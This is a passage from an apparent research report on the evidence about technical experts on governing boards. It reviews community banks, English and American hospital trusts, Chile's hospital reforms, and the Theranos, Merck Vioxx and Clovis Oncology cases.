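A bank's financial trouble can also change the makeup of its board. Bennett, Puri and Soto (2024) studied the board records and minutes of failed community banks and found that more directors, particularly independent ones, left in times of distress. If a lawyer and a doctor resign as losses mount, the share of bankers on the board rises because the bank is failing.

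Almandoz and Tilcsik adjusted for the fact that some banks are more likely than others to have many bankers on the board. They appear to have used a marginal structural model, which gives extra weight to banks whose boards are unusual for their circumstances. For example, if 80 of 100 fast-growing banks have many bankers on the board and 20 have few, each of the 80 gets a weight of 1.25 and each of the 20 a weight of 5, so both groups count as 100 banks. Once the slow-growing banks are weighted by the same method, growth can no longer explain a difference in failures between banks with many bankers on the board and banks with few.

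Researchers can control only for things they can measure, such as a bank's growth, which appears in its accounts, and not for its owners' appetite for risk. If reckless owners had hired bankers in all circumstances, there would probably have been more failures across the whole sample, which Almandoz and Tilcsik did not find. But if owners had hired bankers specifically in order to grow fast, that would have produced the pattern they found.

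Minton and colleagues could not make the best check, comparing each bank with itself before and after an expert joined, because boards changed too little in six years. Instead they used each year's board to predict later results. They also checked whether powerful chief executives had picked compliant experts to approve plans already made, and found no evidence of this. They concede that banks more willing to take risks may have hired more experts, and that these banks might even have done worse without them.

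Froneberg and colleagues reduced the problem by studying cooperative banks that faced the same rules, had similar business models and served similar regions. But until 2009, when a new law let the German regulator vet supervisory board members, these banks could choose whom they liked, so a bank that wanted to take more risk could still have chosen different members than a cautious bank would.

Gilani and colleagues tried hardest to find appointments that had nothing to do with a bank's own plans. One of their methods uses location, because a bank in a city with many financiers can recruit a financial expert more easily than a rural bank can, whatever it intends to do with its capital. Location is an instrument here, meaning an outside influence on a choice, and it gives a fair test only if it affects the outcome solely through that choice. That is debatable, because a city with many financiers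 also has different borrowers, rivals and investors.

Gilani and colleagues' other method uses the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law of July 2010, which led banks to recruit financial experts for their risk committees. The Act left banks less choice over these appointments, but it also tightened supervision of the larger banks, and they use it elsewhere in the paper to measure that tightening. It is therefore hard to be sure which change made banks hold more capital. This is still the best evidence among these studies that expert directors can make a bank safer, though it comes from a period of unusually strict regulation.

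### Companies outside banking

Bankers also sit on the boards of other companies, as experts in finance but not in the company's trade. Güner, Malmendier and Tate (2008) found that companies borrowed more after commercial bankers joined their boards. Most of the extra money went to firms that already had good credit and few good investments to make. Companies with investment bankers on the board issued larger bonds and made worse acquisitions. The bankers clearly influenced decisions, but the lenders' interests seem to have shaped their advice. Froneberg and colleagues read the study as showing that bankers do harm mainly when their interests conflict with the company's.

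Studies of directors who know the company's own industry are more favourable. *Does Independent Industry Expertise Improve Board Effectiveness?*, which examines the turnover of bank chief executives, reviews several. Wang, Xie and Zhu (2015) found that boards whose independent directors knew the industry were more likely to replace the chief executive after poor results. This finding and work by Dass and others (2014) both fit the explanation that directors who know an industry can get and understand information about it more easily.

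Replacing a chief executive after bad results takes a different skill from noticing a danger before it affects results. Industry experts may be better at telling a manager's failure from a bad year for the whole industry, because they know how rivals are doing. But if a neglected plant is still profitable, a board that responds faster to poor profits would have no reason to act.

Other findings suggest that experts are useful when there is a right answer to check. Agrawal and Chadha (2005), cited by Minton and colleagues, found that companies with more financial expertise on the board had to correct their published accounts less often. An accountant can check accounts against rules, but nobody can check a construction loan that way until the borrower pays or defaults. Several studies have found that a company's shares rise when it announces that it has appointed a financial expert. That is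 evidence of what investors believe about experts, but those beliefs may be mistaken, since investors were also rewarding banks for taking risks in 2006.

Directors do not always learn much from experience, even about their own job. Boivie (2025), in *Do boards learn to hire?*, examined the 1,500 companies in a broad American share index from 1999 to 2020 and found that directors who had chosen a chief executive before did slightly worse the next time. Directors help make only a few such choices, and each takes years to prove right or wrong, so they have little to learn from. Directors who oversee accident risk have the same difficulty because accidents are rare.

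In new companies, too, more experts seem to help only up to a point. *Can too many experts hurt your venture?* (Cotton, 2017) describes a Stanford study of 231 surgical instrument companies, which counted the professional users of the product who served as inventors, executives or board members. These users improved a company's chances, but failures rose when there were too many of them. *What's the Sweet Spot for Experts?* (STVP, 2024), a Stanford talk, puts the best proportion at about 40 per cent of a team. It recommends experts more strongly as directors than as chief executives, because an expert chief executive tends to choose safe ideas.

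Almandoz and Tilcsik's bankers were too bold and these chief executives too cautious, but both groups may have preferred what they knew. An experienced banker is familiar with construction loans, and a surgeon is familiar with last year's instrument. If so, experts on a board will push towards caution or risk depending on which is the established practice in their field. The 40 per cent figure describes whole teams at start-ups, so it would be a mistake to apply it to the board of a large company.

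Companies have begun to recruit directors with expertise in AI, cybersecurity and sustainability, but there is no long record of failures to judge them by. The evidence so far comes mainly from interviews about how they behave. According to the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Motivations and Thinking Style*, some of these specialists speak on other subjects only if the chair asks them. A study that counts them as experts would therefore include people who take little part in most decisions. Measures that rely on published biographies are open to the same doubt, because some of the Canadian directors Couchoux interviewed did not feel expert in the subjects on their own résumés.

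### From bank failures to physical hazards

Banks share some of the features that make high-hazard firms hard to govern, though the harm they cause is financial. So it seems reasonable to infer from these studies that experts can become overconfident about a familiar risk, and that other directors may fail to challenge them.

The finding that experts take more risk is less likely to carry over to high-hazard firms. Banks make money by taking risks, and a director who recommends a riskier loan can point to a higher interest rate. At a chemical plant, the reward for taking more risk is usually a saving on maintenance, staff or time. An engineer on the board has no obvious reason to like those savings more than a lawyer does, and might like them less after seeing corroded pipes firsthand.

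Bank failures also depend heavily on the economy. Almandoz and Tilcsik's data include the 2008 crisis, when property prices fell across the country and exposed similar bets at hundreds of banks. Their result may therefore reflect one kind of mistake, lending too much before a crash, more than a general weakness of expert boards. Reactor accidents and food contamination rarely have a common trigger like this. They also don't always bankrupt the company, so a study that counted only corporate failures would have recorded Blue Bell as a success because it survived.

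Non-experts can also contribute more at a bank. A lawyer or doctor who has bought a house and run a practice can ask a banker how a builder with no tenants will repay a loan, but would struggle to ask a useful question about a reactor's cooling system. Directors from other professions can provide the benefit that Almandoz and Tilcsik found only if they can follow the discussion.

Their comparison was also between boards with some bankers and boards with many, since most of the boards they studied had at least two. They recommend balancing bankers with experts from other fields, and say that their results are no reason to avoid bankers. A utility with no nuclear engineer on its board, or a drug company with no scientist, is outside the range they studied.

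## Are hospitals safer when clinicians sit on the board?

Hospitals are the best place to look for a link between expert directors and physical harm. A large country has hundreds of them, most answer to a board, and they record deaths and infections every year, so researchers can compare boards on patient deaths as well as finances. The technical experts here are clinicians, meaning doctors, nurses and other health professionals such as physiotherapists.

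### English hospital boards

The most detailed evidence comes from England's National Health Service (NHS), where public hospitals belong to trusts, each with its own board. In *Clinicians on the board*, Veronesi, Kirkpatrick and Vallascas (2013) recorded each director's qualifications from trusts' websites and annual reports. Their 240 yearly records span 2006 to 2009 and covered 102 of the 169 acute hospital trusts by the final year. On average, 14 per cent of directors were doctors and 12 per cent were nurses or other clinicians.

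Most of these clinicians were executives, partly because every trust's board had to include a medical director and a nurse director. So the study is mainly about experts who work in the hospital and answer to its chief executive. It provides little evidence about independent directors with clinical training.

The Healthcare Commission, then the regulator, rated each trust's quality from 1 (weak) to 4 (excellent), using dozens of standards and indicators on matters such as safety, infection rates and waiting times. Trusts where clinicians held less than about a fifth of board seats averaged 2.92, and those where they held more than about 31 per cent averaged 3.36. Veronesi and colleagues then estimated how an otherwise typical trust's rating would change with more doctors on the board, in effect comparing one doctor on a board of twelve with two on a board of eleven.

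| Quality rating | Chance with 8% doctors | Chance with 18% doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weak) | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 18.7% | 14.0% |
| 3 | 54.1% | 52.8% |
| 4 (excellent) | 22.8% | 30.2% |

After all adjustments for the trust's size, patients and legal status, the result for doctors was significant only at the 10 per cent level, so it could be chance. The ratings also relied heavily on trusts' assessments of themselves, and critics accused trusts of inflating their scores. A doctor on the board might therefore raise a trust's rating by improving its self-assessment rather than its care.

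Veronesi and colleagues repeated the analysis using deaths, which are harder to embellish. Their measure was the standardised mortality ratio, which compares a hospital's deaths with the number expected for patients like its own, set at 100. Trusts with more doctors on the board had lower ratios. The estimates imply a ratio 6 to 8 points lower for a board with a second doctor, depending on the adjustments. The margin of error on the 6-point estimate runs from about 1 point to 11.

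Six fewer deaths for every hundred expected is a large effect for one director in eleven to have, which suggests that the number of doctors on the board partly reflects something else about the trust. Critics also fault the mortality measure for mixing deaths that better care could have prevented with deaths it could not. The measure's correlation with the regulator's rating was only 16 per cent.

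Nurses and other clinicians showed no significant link with the ratings. Veronesi and colleagues called the influence of nurse directors negligible, which is probably too strong. Their estimate for nurses and other clinicians is about a quarter of the one for doctors, but its margin of error includes both zero and the doctors' figure. Many boards had only the one nurse the rules required, so there was little variation to study. *Roles and behaviours of diligent and dynamic healthcare boards* reports strong leadership from nurses on four of the six English boards observed. One chief nurse described the job as "pricking the conscience of the board continuously".

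### What patients noticed

*Clinical Leadership and the Changing Governance of Public Hospitals* (Veronesi, Kirkpatrick and Altanlar, 2015) used patients' views, which the 2013 study did not. These came from the NHS's yearly survey, which goes to 850 recent inpatients at each trust and covers matters such as waiting, cleanliness, pain control and whether staff explained the side effects of medicines. The data consisted of 272 yearly records from 99 trusts.

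Trusts with more clinicians on the board had better scores, but the difference was small. In all but one model, trusts scored 0.2 to 0.8 points higher out of 100 when the share of clinicians on the board was 10 percentage points higher. Boards with three clinicians did no better than boards with the required two, but boards with four scored about half a point higher and boards with five or more about 0.8 points higher. The researchers suggest that clinicians need to make up roughly 30 per cent of a board before they can challenge how it works. The scores also come from a survey of patients' experience, and patients can report that a nurse was kind or the ward was noisy, but not usually that a surgeon chose the wrong operation.

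The link appeared only in Foundation Trusts, which could keep their surpluses and faced lighter regulation. In other trusts, adding clinicians made no detectable difference, plausibly because a doctor's advice is of little use to a board that isn't free to act on it. Consistent with this, hospitals in seven European countries had fuller systems for managing quality where doctors in management had formal power to make decisions, according to *Medicine and management in European hospitals*.

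Veronesi and colleagues cite Mid Staffordshire, a Foundation Trust whose failures led to a public inquiry, as a warning that an autonomous board can still concentrate on its finances and immediate targets. Like every other trust, Mid Staffordshire had to have a doctor and a nurse on its board.

Trusts chaired by a clinician tended to have worse scores, by 1.4 points or more in five of the six models. Only 7 per cent of boards, or about twenty yearly records, had such a chair, so the result may be due to chance. It could also arise because lay directors find it harder to contradict a doctor who is running the meeting.

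### Attention to quality

A board can pay attention to patient safety without any clinicians on it. *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety* (Parand, Dopson and colleagues, 2014) reviews a survey by Jha and Epstein (2010) of the boards of more than 700 American hospitals. Only 63 per cent put quality on the agenda of every meeting, and 42 per cent spent at least a fifth of their time on it. Boards of high-performing hospitals were more likely than those of low-performing ones to do both, and to have a quality committee.

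Jiang and colleagues (2009) surveyed 490 American hospitals and compared the results with 20 measures of care and with deaths from heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. Hospitals with more doctors on the board's quality committee did better on both. Adding doctors to that committee is easier than changing the whole board, and it puts their expertise where the board already discusses the hazard. But neither survey could show whether an attentive board had improved its hospital or a well-run hospital had produced an attentive board.

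### Doctors as chief executives

Goodall's *Physician-leaders and hospital performance* (2011) studied the 100 highest-ranked American hospitals in each of three specialties: cancer, digestive disorders and heart disease. In cancer, doctors ran 33 of the top 50 hospitals and 18 of the next 50. VoxEU's *Should physicians manage hospitals* reports that, across the three specialties, hospitals run by doctors scored 8 to 9 points higher than the others, or about 25 per cent.

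The list contains only hospitals that had already succeeded, and the ranking depends partly on reputation among specialists. A famous teaching hospital may appoint a distinguished doctor because it is famous. A later study of the same magazine's rankings, *Leadership Practices, Organization Structure, and Other Factors*, again found that hospitals run by doctors ranked higher, with most of the difference in the top quarter. The number of doctors on the executive board was weakly correlated with rank, and the link was no longer significant after adjustment for other differences between the hospitals.

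The advantage mostly disappears in a broader sample. *Comparison of Quality Measures From US Hospitals* (See, Shreve and colleagues, 2022) started with 6,162 American hospitals, 6 per cent of them run by doctors. Major teaching hospitals made up 21 per cent of the hospitals run by doctors but 4 per cent of the others, and far fewer of the doctors' hospitals were for-profit. Patients were more willing to recommend hospitals run by doctors, but the gap was no longer significant after adjusting for differences like these. Safety grades hardly differed even before the adjustment, with 34 per cent of the doctors' hospitals and 33 per cent of the others earning an A in spring 2019. *Does the Chief Executive Officer (CEO)'s Educational Background Have an Impact* compared only academic hospitals, which removes much of the difference in prestige. Hospitals whose chief executives had a medical degree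 alone had nearly the same average safety grade as those whose chief executives had no medical education.

### Do good hospitals attract doctors?

Published studies look very favourable to clinicians, but most cannot show that clinicians made the hospitals better. *Clinical leadership and hospital performance* (Sarto and Veronesi, 2016) reviewed 19 quantitative studies, and all but one of those that measured quality of care reported a benefit. However, 84 per cent of the 19 looked at hospitals at a single point in time, so the apparent benefit could arise because good hospitals attract doctors.

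In a 2013 study, Veronesi and colleagues tried to work out whether doctors improve a trust's ratings or good ratings attract doctors. They used one year's board to predict the next year's rating, and trusts with more doctors on the board still had better ratings. Those trusts can't have recruited the doctors in response to the good rating, because the rating came later. But the link could still come from trusts that had been good for a decade and had plenty of doctors on their boards throughout.

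The study also used the chief executive's background and the size of the local population as instruments to predict the share of doctors on the board. The chief executive's background is a poor choice because the chief executive sits on the board, so appointing a doctor to the job automatically raises the share. A successful trust may also find it easier to recruit a doctor as chief executive.

The 2015 patient survey study compared each trust with itself as its board changed, a better test that Minton and colleagues could not run on banks. The link remained, so a fixed advantage such as a newer building or a wealthier district cannot explain it. Changes in a trust's finances still could, because a trust with spare cash can both release senior doctors for management work and hire more ward staff. The 2013 study lists spare resources as a factor it could not control for.

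The most convincing evidence on whether a change in hospital leadership affects the number of deaths comes from a reform in Chile, though it concerns chief executives, not boards. In 2004 doctors ran 99 per cent of Chile's public hospitals. The government then introduced open competition and higher pay for chief executives, a few hospitals at a time. *Managers and Public Hospital Performance* (Muñoz and Otero, 2025) compares hospitals that had just adopted the system with others that had not. Deaths in hospital fell by about 8 per cent over three years, from an average of 2.6 per cent of patients, or roughly one fewer death for every 480 patients. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and the paper found no sign that the reformed hospitals were treating healthier people.

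The reform worked mainly by replacing doctors who had no management training. Trained managers accounted for most of the improvement, and it made no difference whether they were also doctors. Muñoz and Otero warn that better managers may be more likely to study management. The new chief executives also earned about 25 per cent more, so better pay may have attracted better candidates.

Chilean hospitals had plenty of medical knowledge below the chief executive but lacked management skill, so their results don't show that medical knowledge is unimportant. Bloom, Lemos and colleagues (2017), in *Healthy Business*, found a related pattern in nine countries, where hospitals near universities that taught both medicine and business were better managed and had lower death rates.

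Muñoz and Otero also cite Janke, Propper and Sadun (2024), who found little evidence that individual chief executives affect the performance of NHS hospitals. If the most powerful person in an English trust has little influence on results, adding a second doctor to its board is unlikely to cut deaths by 6 per cent. Clinicians on NHS boards may well do some good, but much less than the mortality estimates imply.

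### What it costs

Several studies link doctors' involvement in running hospitals to higher operating costs or lower margins. Succi and Alexander (1999) found higher operating costs per admission among 1,220 American hospitals where doctors were more involved in management and on the board. In Taiwan, *Hospital Board of Directors' Composition and Financial Performance* (Chen, Hsieh and Hsiao, 2021) followed 32 non-profit hospitals for twelve years. The average gross operating margin was 9.7 per cent, and a share of doctors on the board ten percentage points higher was associated with a margin 1.4 points lower. Final income did not differ significantly, and among large hospitals the share of doctors had no significant effect.

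Chen and colleagues did not measure what happened to patients, so their study cannot show whether a lower margin reflects waste or spending on care, such as more nurses on the night shift. Kaiser and others measured both finances and patient outcomes, and found lower mortality and more satisfied patients alongside worse finances, according to the review *Do health-care institutions perform better under leaders with medical or non-medical backgrounds*. However, several early American studies found higher margins at hospitals with doctors on the board.

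Doctors can also have interests of their own. Brickley and colleagues found that American non-profit hospitals with more doctors on the board received less in donations, and suggested that donors feared the doctors would steer the money towards their own practices. Addicott (2008) found that some doctors on five English cancer network boards argued first for their own specialty. When a surgeon asks for a new operating theatre, lay directors will struggle to tell whether the advice is good.

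### Why a hospital is a favourable case

Expertise probably works best where feedback is frequent, and few high-hazard organisations get as much of it as hospitals. A hospital that admits 50,000 patients a year and loses 2.6 per cent of them has 1,300 deaths. If worse care raised deaths by 8 per cent, there would be 104 more. Chance alone moves the yearly total by about 36 in either direction, so the rise would stand out within a year, provided the patients were no sicker than before. A hospital a tenth of the size would need about five years of records to detect the same 8 per cent rise with the confidence most researchers require. If a reactor became 8 per cent more dangerous, the change would not be detectable from its record within anyone's career.

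Frequent outcomes help train the expert, because a doctor who misjudges a treatment often learns of it within days. They also let other directors check what the expert tells them. A lay director who hears that infections are under control can ask for last month's count. The community bank results fit this argument, since bankers on the board became a liability where recent loans had not had time to go bad. But the argument remains an inference, because none of these studies compares expert directors in industries with fast and slow feedback.

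A clinical director can also see much of the hazard directly. The medical director of an English trust works among the doctors whose errors cause harm, can read a patient's notes, and can recognise an understaffed ward by walking through it. Veronesi and colleagues add that doctors are more willing to accept changes from someone who has done their job. This willingness matters in a hospital, where hundreds of professionals make their own decisions about patients, but perhaps less in a plant where operators follow written procedures.

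Mistakes in hospitals are usually easier to reverse, too. If a board approves a poor discharge policy, the harm builds up patient by patient, and the board can change the policy after the first bad quarter. A drug company learns about harm in batches, when trial results arrive or after thousands of people have taken the product, and its directors may face only a few such decisions while they serve. A nuclear utility that wrongly approves a restart may have no chance to correct the mistake.

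## What have scientist directors and advisory boards done in biotech and drug companies?

Drug companies employ scientists in their laboratories and often have a few on their governing boards, and most young biotech firms also recruit well-known professors to a scientific advisory board. A company can have scientists in all these roles and still carry on after a bad result, as Theranos, Merck and Clovis Oncology did in different ways.

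### How a scientific advisory board works

In a young firm the founders usually pick the members of the scientific advisory board, often from among their former teachers and colleagues, and in a larger firm the head of research does. No law requires such a board, so its form varies. Typically a handful of members meet a few times a year under a confidentiality agreement and advise managers by phone in between. Management sets the agenda and prepares the data. Most of the questions are about research, such as which disease to target first or why an animal study failed.

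Small firms are short of cash and often pay advisers partly in shares or options. Suppose an adviser gets an option to buy 0.1 per cent of a company at today's value of $50 million. If a trial succeeds and the company becomes worth $500 million, the option is worth $450,000. If the trial fails, the option is worth nothing, but the adviser loses no money. The adviser therefore gains from any decision that gives the drug another chance. A professor also has a reputation to protect, which counters this incentive. An adviser who disagrees strongly can resign, though the confidentiality agreement may prevent a public explanation.

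Researchers have mostly studied what advisory boards do for the company, such as whether famous advisers help it attract investors, work with universities, win patents or go public. These results may partly reflect selection, because a professor with ten invitations will probably accept the most promising one. They also don't measure patient safety. Investors who can't judge the data may rely on famous names, which can help a firm raise money whether or not its product is safe.

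In large trials, other bodies protect patients. An ethics committee reviews the plan. A data monitoring committee, a small group of outside doctors and statisticians, can look at the results during the trial and recommend stopping it. The monitoring committee's job normally ends with the trial, so it has no say in how the company later describes the results or sells the drug.

Some large drug companies, including Merck, also have a research committee of the governing board. The committee's members are directors, so unlike advisers they have votes and a duty of oversight. But the committee has to cover everything the company is developing in a few meetings a year, and its members may know much less about any one drug than an adviser who works on the disease it targets.

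### Theranos and the experts who came late

Theranos, a California company, said it could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Critics faulted it for filling its governing board with political and security figures, such as former secretary of state Henry Kissinger, instead of scientists. According to BioPharma Dive, it later cut the board from twelve members to five and set up a separate board of counselors, which included Kissinger.

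Theranos announced a much stronger scientific panel in April 2016. Parloff (2016) reported in *Theranos Adds Startlingly Well-Qualified Medical Board* that five of the six new members were past presidents or board members of the American Association for Clinical Chemistry, the professional body for laboratory testing. Two other members had advised the company since 2014. Theranos said in January 2017 that it had formed the scientific and medical advisory board the year before. So it had a few advisers by 2014, but apparently no panel with this depth of laboratory knowledge until 2016.

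Federal inspectors had already visited Theranos's laboratory in Newark, California, when David Helfet, co-chair of the company's advisory board, said in its press release that Theranos had "done what people thought was impossible". Laboratories check a test by running samples whose correct values they already know. Theranos's finger-prick tests failed to meet quality control standards nearly 30 per cent of the time. Other tests failed as often as 87 per cent of the time, according to KQED. Helfet's field is orthopaedic surgery, which is far from clinical chemistry.

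The new members had seen some of the technology before they joined. In Fierce Biotech's *Theranos bolsters scientific board after independent technology review*, Theranos describes three sessions at which it showed its devices to outside experts and "literally took the lid off of the box". But the host of such a session chooses what to show, so a more convincing check would be to split each patient's blood sample, run half on the new machine and half on a conventional one, and publish every pair of results. The sessions also worked as a filter, since experts who left unconvinced were presumably less likely to join the board.

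One physician on the panel, William Foege, later became a voting member of Theranos's governing board. Foege, an epidemiologist and former head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had also been one of the company's counselors. He said in the announcement that the technology's implications for global health "could not be more profound". It is unclear what he knew about the tests' accuracy. An epidemiologist is well placed to judge what cheap blood tests could do for poor countries if they worked, but judging whether they worked required a clinical chemist, so a board that counted Foege as its technical expert would have had an expert in the wrong field.

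Theranos added more advisers in January 2017, when it announced an eight-member technology advisory board with full access to its technology and data. Four of the members belonged to the National Academy of Engineering. The company closed in 2018, and in 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors.

Theranos is a poor test of whether advisory boards work, because the company appointed its strongest panel after inspectors had found the problem. It is better evidence of how a company can use such a panel to reassure investors and patients. A press release naming five leaders of the profession could do that immediately, without committing Theranos to following their advice.

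### What Merck's directors knew about Vioxx

Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx from May 1999 until 30 September 2004, when it withdrew the drug because a trial had shown that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The drug was meant to relieve arthritis with less damage to the stomach than older painkillers.

Merck consulted outside scientists early on about the heart risk of Vioxx. A defence of the company, written in reply to the medical journal article *What have we learnt from Vioxx?*, says Merck discussed the relevant data with distinguished outside consultants, who also considered evidence that drugs of this type might protect the heart. On their recommendation, Merck set up a panel of independent experts to review every reported heart problem without knowing which drug the patient had taken. This advice probably improved safety because it produced better evidence, but the consultants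 had no say in what Merck did with that evidence.

The most important warning came on 9 March 2000, with the results of a trial of 8,000 people called VIGOR. Patients on a high dose of Vioxx had fewer stomach problems than patients on naproxen, an older painkiller, but significantly more problems from blood clots. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show on its own whether Vioxx was causing clots or naproxen was preventing them. A lay director told that naproxen protects the heart would have had little reason to object, but a director who had run trials could have asked what evidence there was that naproxen was so protective, and how soon the company could compare Vioxx with a placebo.

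The warnings became public in August 2001, when researchers at the Cleveland Clinic wrote that the data raised a "cautionary flag" about heart risks. In September, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, in a letter that the company's promotion played down the trial's findings on the heart. Gilmartin had trained in business, while his predecessor, Roy Vagelos, was a physician and researcher.

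Merck's board opened an inquiry into Vioxx in November 2004. A special committee of six outside directors hired a former federal judge, John Martin, whose team of 14 lawyers worked for twenty months and billed about $22 million. Martin concluded that senior managers had acted appropriately, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *In re Vioxx* order (2007). But he criticised "poor judgment and errors", including public statements that played down the drug's danger, according to FDAnews' *Vioxx Report Clears Merck of Ignoring Risks, But Slams "Poor Judgment"*.

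The inquiry's independence is open to doubt. According to Claims Journal (2006), nobody directly asked the team's members whether they had conflicts of interest with Merck, although one member said professional ethics would have required them to raise any. William Bowen, the director who led the special committee, said in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Merck Did Nothing Wrong, Martin Report Says* that Merck had no influence on the findings and that an earlier inquiry he had worked on with Martin had reached unfavourable conclusions. An outside lawyer quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue* said that firms hired for such work are "not paid to be impartial."

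The inquiry's scope matters more than its independence for assessing expert directors. The board asked Martin to investigate senior management. Bowen said the inquiry's main question was whether "the senior people at Merck" had knowingly put people at risk in ways they should not have. An inquiry into managers, commissioned by directors, was unlikely to reveal what the directors themselves had been told, or whether the scientists among them had understood it better than the others.

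Shareholders sued Merck's directors over Vioxx. In May 2006 Judge Stanley Chesler dismissed the suit because the complaint contained no facts showing that any outside director took part in researching, developing, making or selling the drug (Nowicki, 2006, *The Merck Directors and the Vioxx Debacle*). That is a strange requirement, because outside directors don't normally do any of those jobs. It is more useful to ask what they heard about the heart risk and how they responded.

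The shareholders quoted Merck documents about the board's actions on Vioxx in a sealed court filing, but Judge Chesler refused to consider them. An appeals court reversed that refusal in *In Re Merck & Co. Securities & ERISA Litigation* (Smith, 2007) and told him to decide whether the documents could show that the board had recklessly ignored a well-established link between Vioxx and heart disease. In June 2008 Chesler again refused to let the shareholders amend their complaint and closed the case, according to *Judge Closes Merck Derivative Suit Over Vioxx* (Zapata, 2008). The remaining derivative suits were settled in 2010. No trial examined what Merck's scientist directors knew, so we cannot tell from the Vioxx case whether they helped.

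Smith's opinion shows how uncertain science protects directors. The shareholders compared Merck with Tower Air, an airline whose officers allegedly did nothing when the firm's own safety director reported failures in aircraft maintenance. Smith rejected the comparison, partly because those reports were "unquestionably negative" and reached people who ran the airline every day. A board that does nothing about a result like VIGOR's, which has an innocent explanation, is less likely to face legal trouble. But a board also most needs someone who can judge how good that explanation is when it gets such a result.

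The 2010 settlement changed who could speak to the board but did not change its membership. Merck agreed that, for at least four years, it would have two new safety committees and a chief medical officer who was independent of its research laboratories on product safety. Scrip's *Merck & Co alters safety monitoring and pays lawyer fees* (2010) reported that the company admitted no wrongdoing. Newsday's *Merck to appoint drug safety monitors to end suits* reported that the new officer could meet directors with no Merck executive in the room. But the officer still reported to the chief executive.

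A later settlement concerned the cholesterol drug Vytorin. Shareholders claimed that directors of Schering-Plough, which had since merged with Merck, had caused the company to suppress trial results. Merck agreed that for three years it would tell a board committee whenever it had failed to report a trial's results within twelve months, according to Pink Sheet's *Merck Clinical Trial Compliance Settlement Relies On Board Oversight* (2012). Any director can understand a missed deadline, so a rule like this warns the board without relying on a scientist or on a manager's opinion of the result. It would not have flagged the VIGOR trial, though, whose results appeared in a leading journal within the year.

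### Clovis and the second scan

The directors of Clovis Oncology did receive the figures. Clovis was a small company with nothing on the market, and its best hope was a lung cancer drug called rociletinib, or Roci. It was racing AstraZeneca, whose drug Tagrisso treated the same patients. The Delaware judge Slights (2019) refused to dismiss a suit against the board in *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation*. The facts below are the shareholders' account, as in the Blue Bell case.

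The trial measured success by the objective response rate, the percentage of patients whose tumours shrank by a meaningful amount. Clovis had adopted RECIST, a widely used set of rules for measuring tumours. The shareholders read those rules to mean that a response counts only if a later scan confirms it.

A second scan can rule out most false responses to a drug. Suppose a drug lastingly shrinks the tumours of 30 patients in 100, and measurement error makes a tumour look smaller in 15 per cent of the other 70. One scan would suggest a response rate of about 40 per cent. If the errors on the second scan are independent of those on the first, only one or two false responses will remain, and the rate falls to about 32 per cent. The rate also looks too high early in a trial, when many patients have had only one scan.

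The board heard about the problem repeatedly:

| Date | What the board saw | What Clovis told the public |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | 58 per cent, which managers expected to improve with patients' "second and third scans" | 58 per cent |
| Autumn 2014 | 63 per cent, partly unconfirmed, beside Tagrisso's confirmed 70 per cent | 67 per cent in November |
| December 2014 | A forecast of less than 60 per cent, and possibly less than 50 | A figure of about 60 per cent "per RECIST" |
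| April 2015 | No group of patients above 53.3 per cent, and some as low as 37.1 | 59 per cent in a leading medical journal |
| October 2015 | 46 per cent, marked as a mix of confirmed and unconfirmed | 60 per cent in early November |

Directors could have spotted the problem with simple arithmetic. According to another 2014 report to the board, only 80 per cent of unconfirmed responses went on to be confirmed. If none of the responses in the 58 per cent figure had yet been confirmed, the rate would fall to about 46 per cent, and it would stay at 58 only if all of them had been. The final data, in July 2015, showed an even lower rate of 42 per cent. A week after managers received the data, the whole board signed the prospectus for a $316 million share sale, which gave the rate as 60 per cent. After the FDA asked for more data, Clovis put the confirmed rate at 28 to 34 per cent. It disclosed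 this on 16 November 2015, and its shares immediately fell 70 per cent.

The board also had warnings about patient safety. In April 2014 it received a report that 6.2 per cent of patients had a severe form of QT prolongation, a disturbance of the heart's electrical rhythm that can be fatal. Clovis continued to describe the side effects as manageable. By late 2015 the company had given the FDA a figure of 12 per cent. Staff had also found 238 deviations by September 2015 from the trial's rules on informed consent, patient eligibility and reporting side effects. The board heard about several of these only in December, after the share price had collapsed. Directors discussed Roci for hours at their meetings, but they seem to have learned the figure investors were watching sooner than they learned how patients were being treated.

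### Why the court counted expertise against the directors

To win this kind of case, shareholders must show that directors knew they were failing in their duty. The Clovis directors argued that the shareholders had alleged no facts suggesting the board understood a "highly technical detail" of how to count responses. Slights rejected that defence at this stage, writing that "the Board was comprised of experts" and that the RECIST criteria were well known in the industry. It is harder for experts than for directors without scientific training to claim they missed the meaning of a slide marked "unconfirmed".

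Slights's other reasons make it a poor strategy to appoint directors who can plausibly say they didn't understand the data. Clovis had raised money on the strength of the response rate, so any director had a reason to learn what it meant, and Slights thought the slides should at least have prompted questions. He also thought these points made it unreasonable to rely on managers' word. A lay board shown the same slides would have had a somewhat better defence, but it could still have failed.

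Slights used "experts" loosely. Only Keith Flaherty, a Harvard physician who had led many first-in-human trials, clearly fits this report's definition of a technical expert. Four other directors had backgrounds in health care venture capital, and two of those had doctorates. The chief executive and two more directors had run drug or biotech companies. Flaherty also sat on the committee responsible for overseeing compliance with FDA rules. Clovis therefore had an experienced trial investigator in an almost ideal position, but according to the shareholders, the board still did nothing.

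Their financial interests may explain part of it. The directors and the finance chief together owned more than 17 per cent of Clovis, and admitting a lower rate would have hurt the company in its race with AstraZeneca. But Slights dismissed the insider trading claim, because the directors had kept at least 96 per cent of their shares and lost money along with other shareholders. They seem more likely to have believed in the drug than to have known it was failing and wanted to sell.

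The experts may also have seen the asterisk and thought it routine. The directors argued that the FDA allowed unconfirmed figures as interim results for drugs on its fast track, and Slights accepted that they might prove this later. If the experts did think it routine, their familiarity with trials may have done harm, because a lawyer or accountant on the board might have asked why one company's number had a footnote and its rival's did not.

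Better oversight might not have saved Clovis, because Roci may not have worked. Slights warned that this would make it hard for the shareholders to prove the board had caused the loss. But better oversight would have given an accurate number sooner to investors and to doctors deciding whether to enrol a patient in the trial. The company later settled one investor suit for $142 million and paid a $20 million penalty to the US securities regulator. Potter Anderson's *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2019) describes the shareholders' suit against the board as the first oversight suit to pass the early stage after the Blue Bell ruling.

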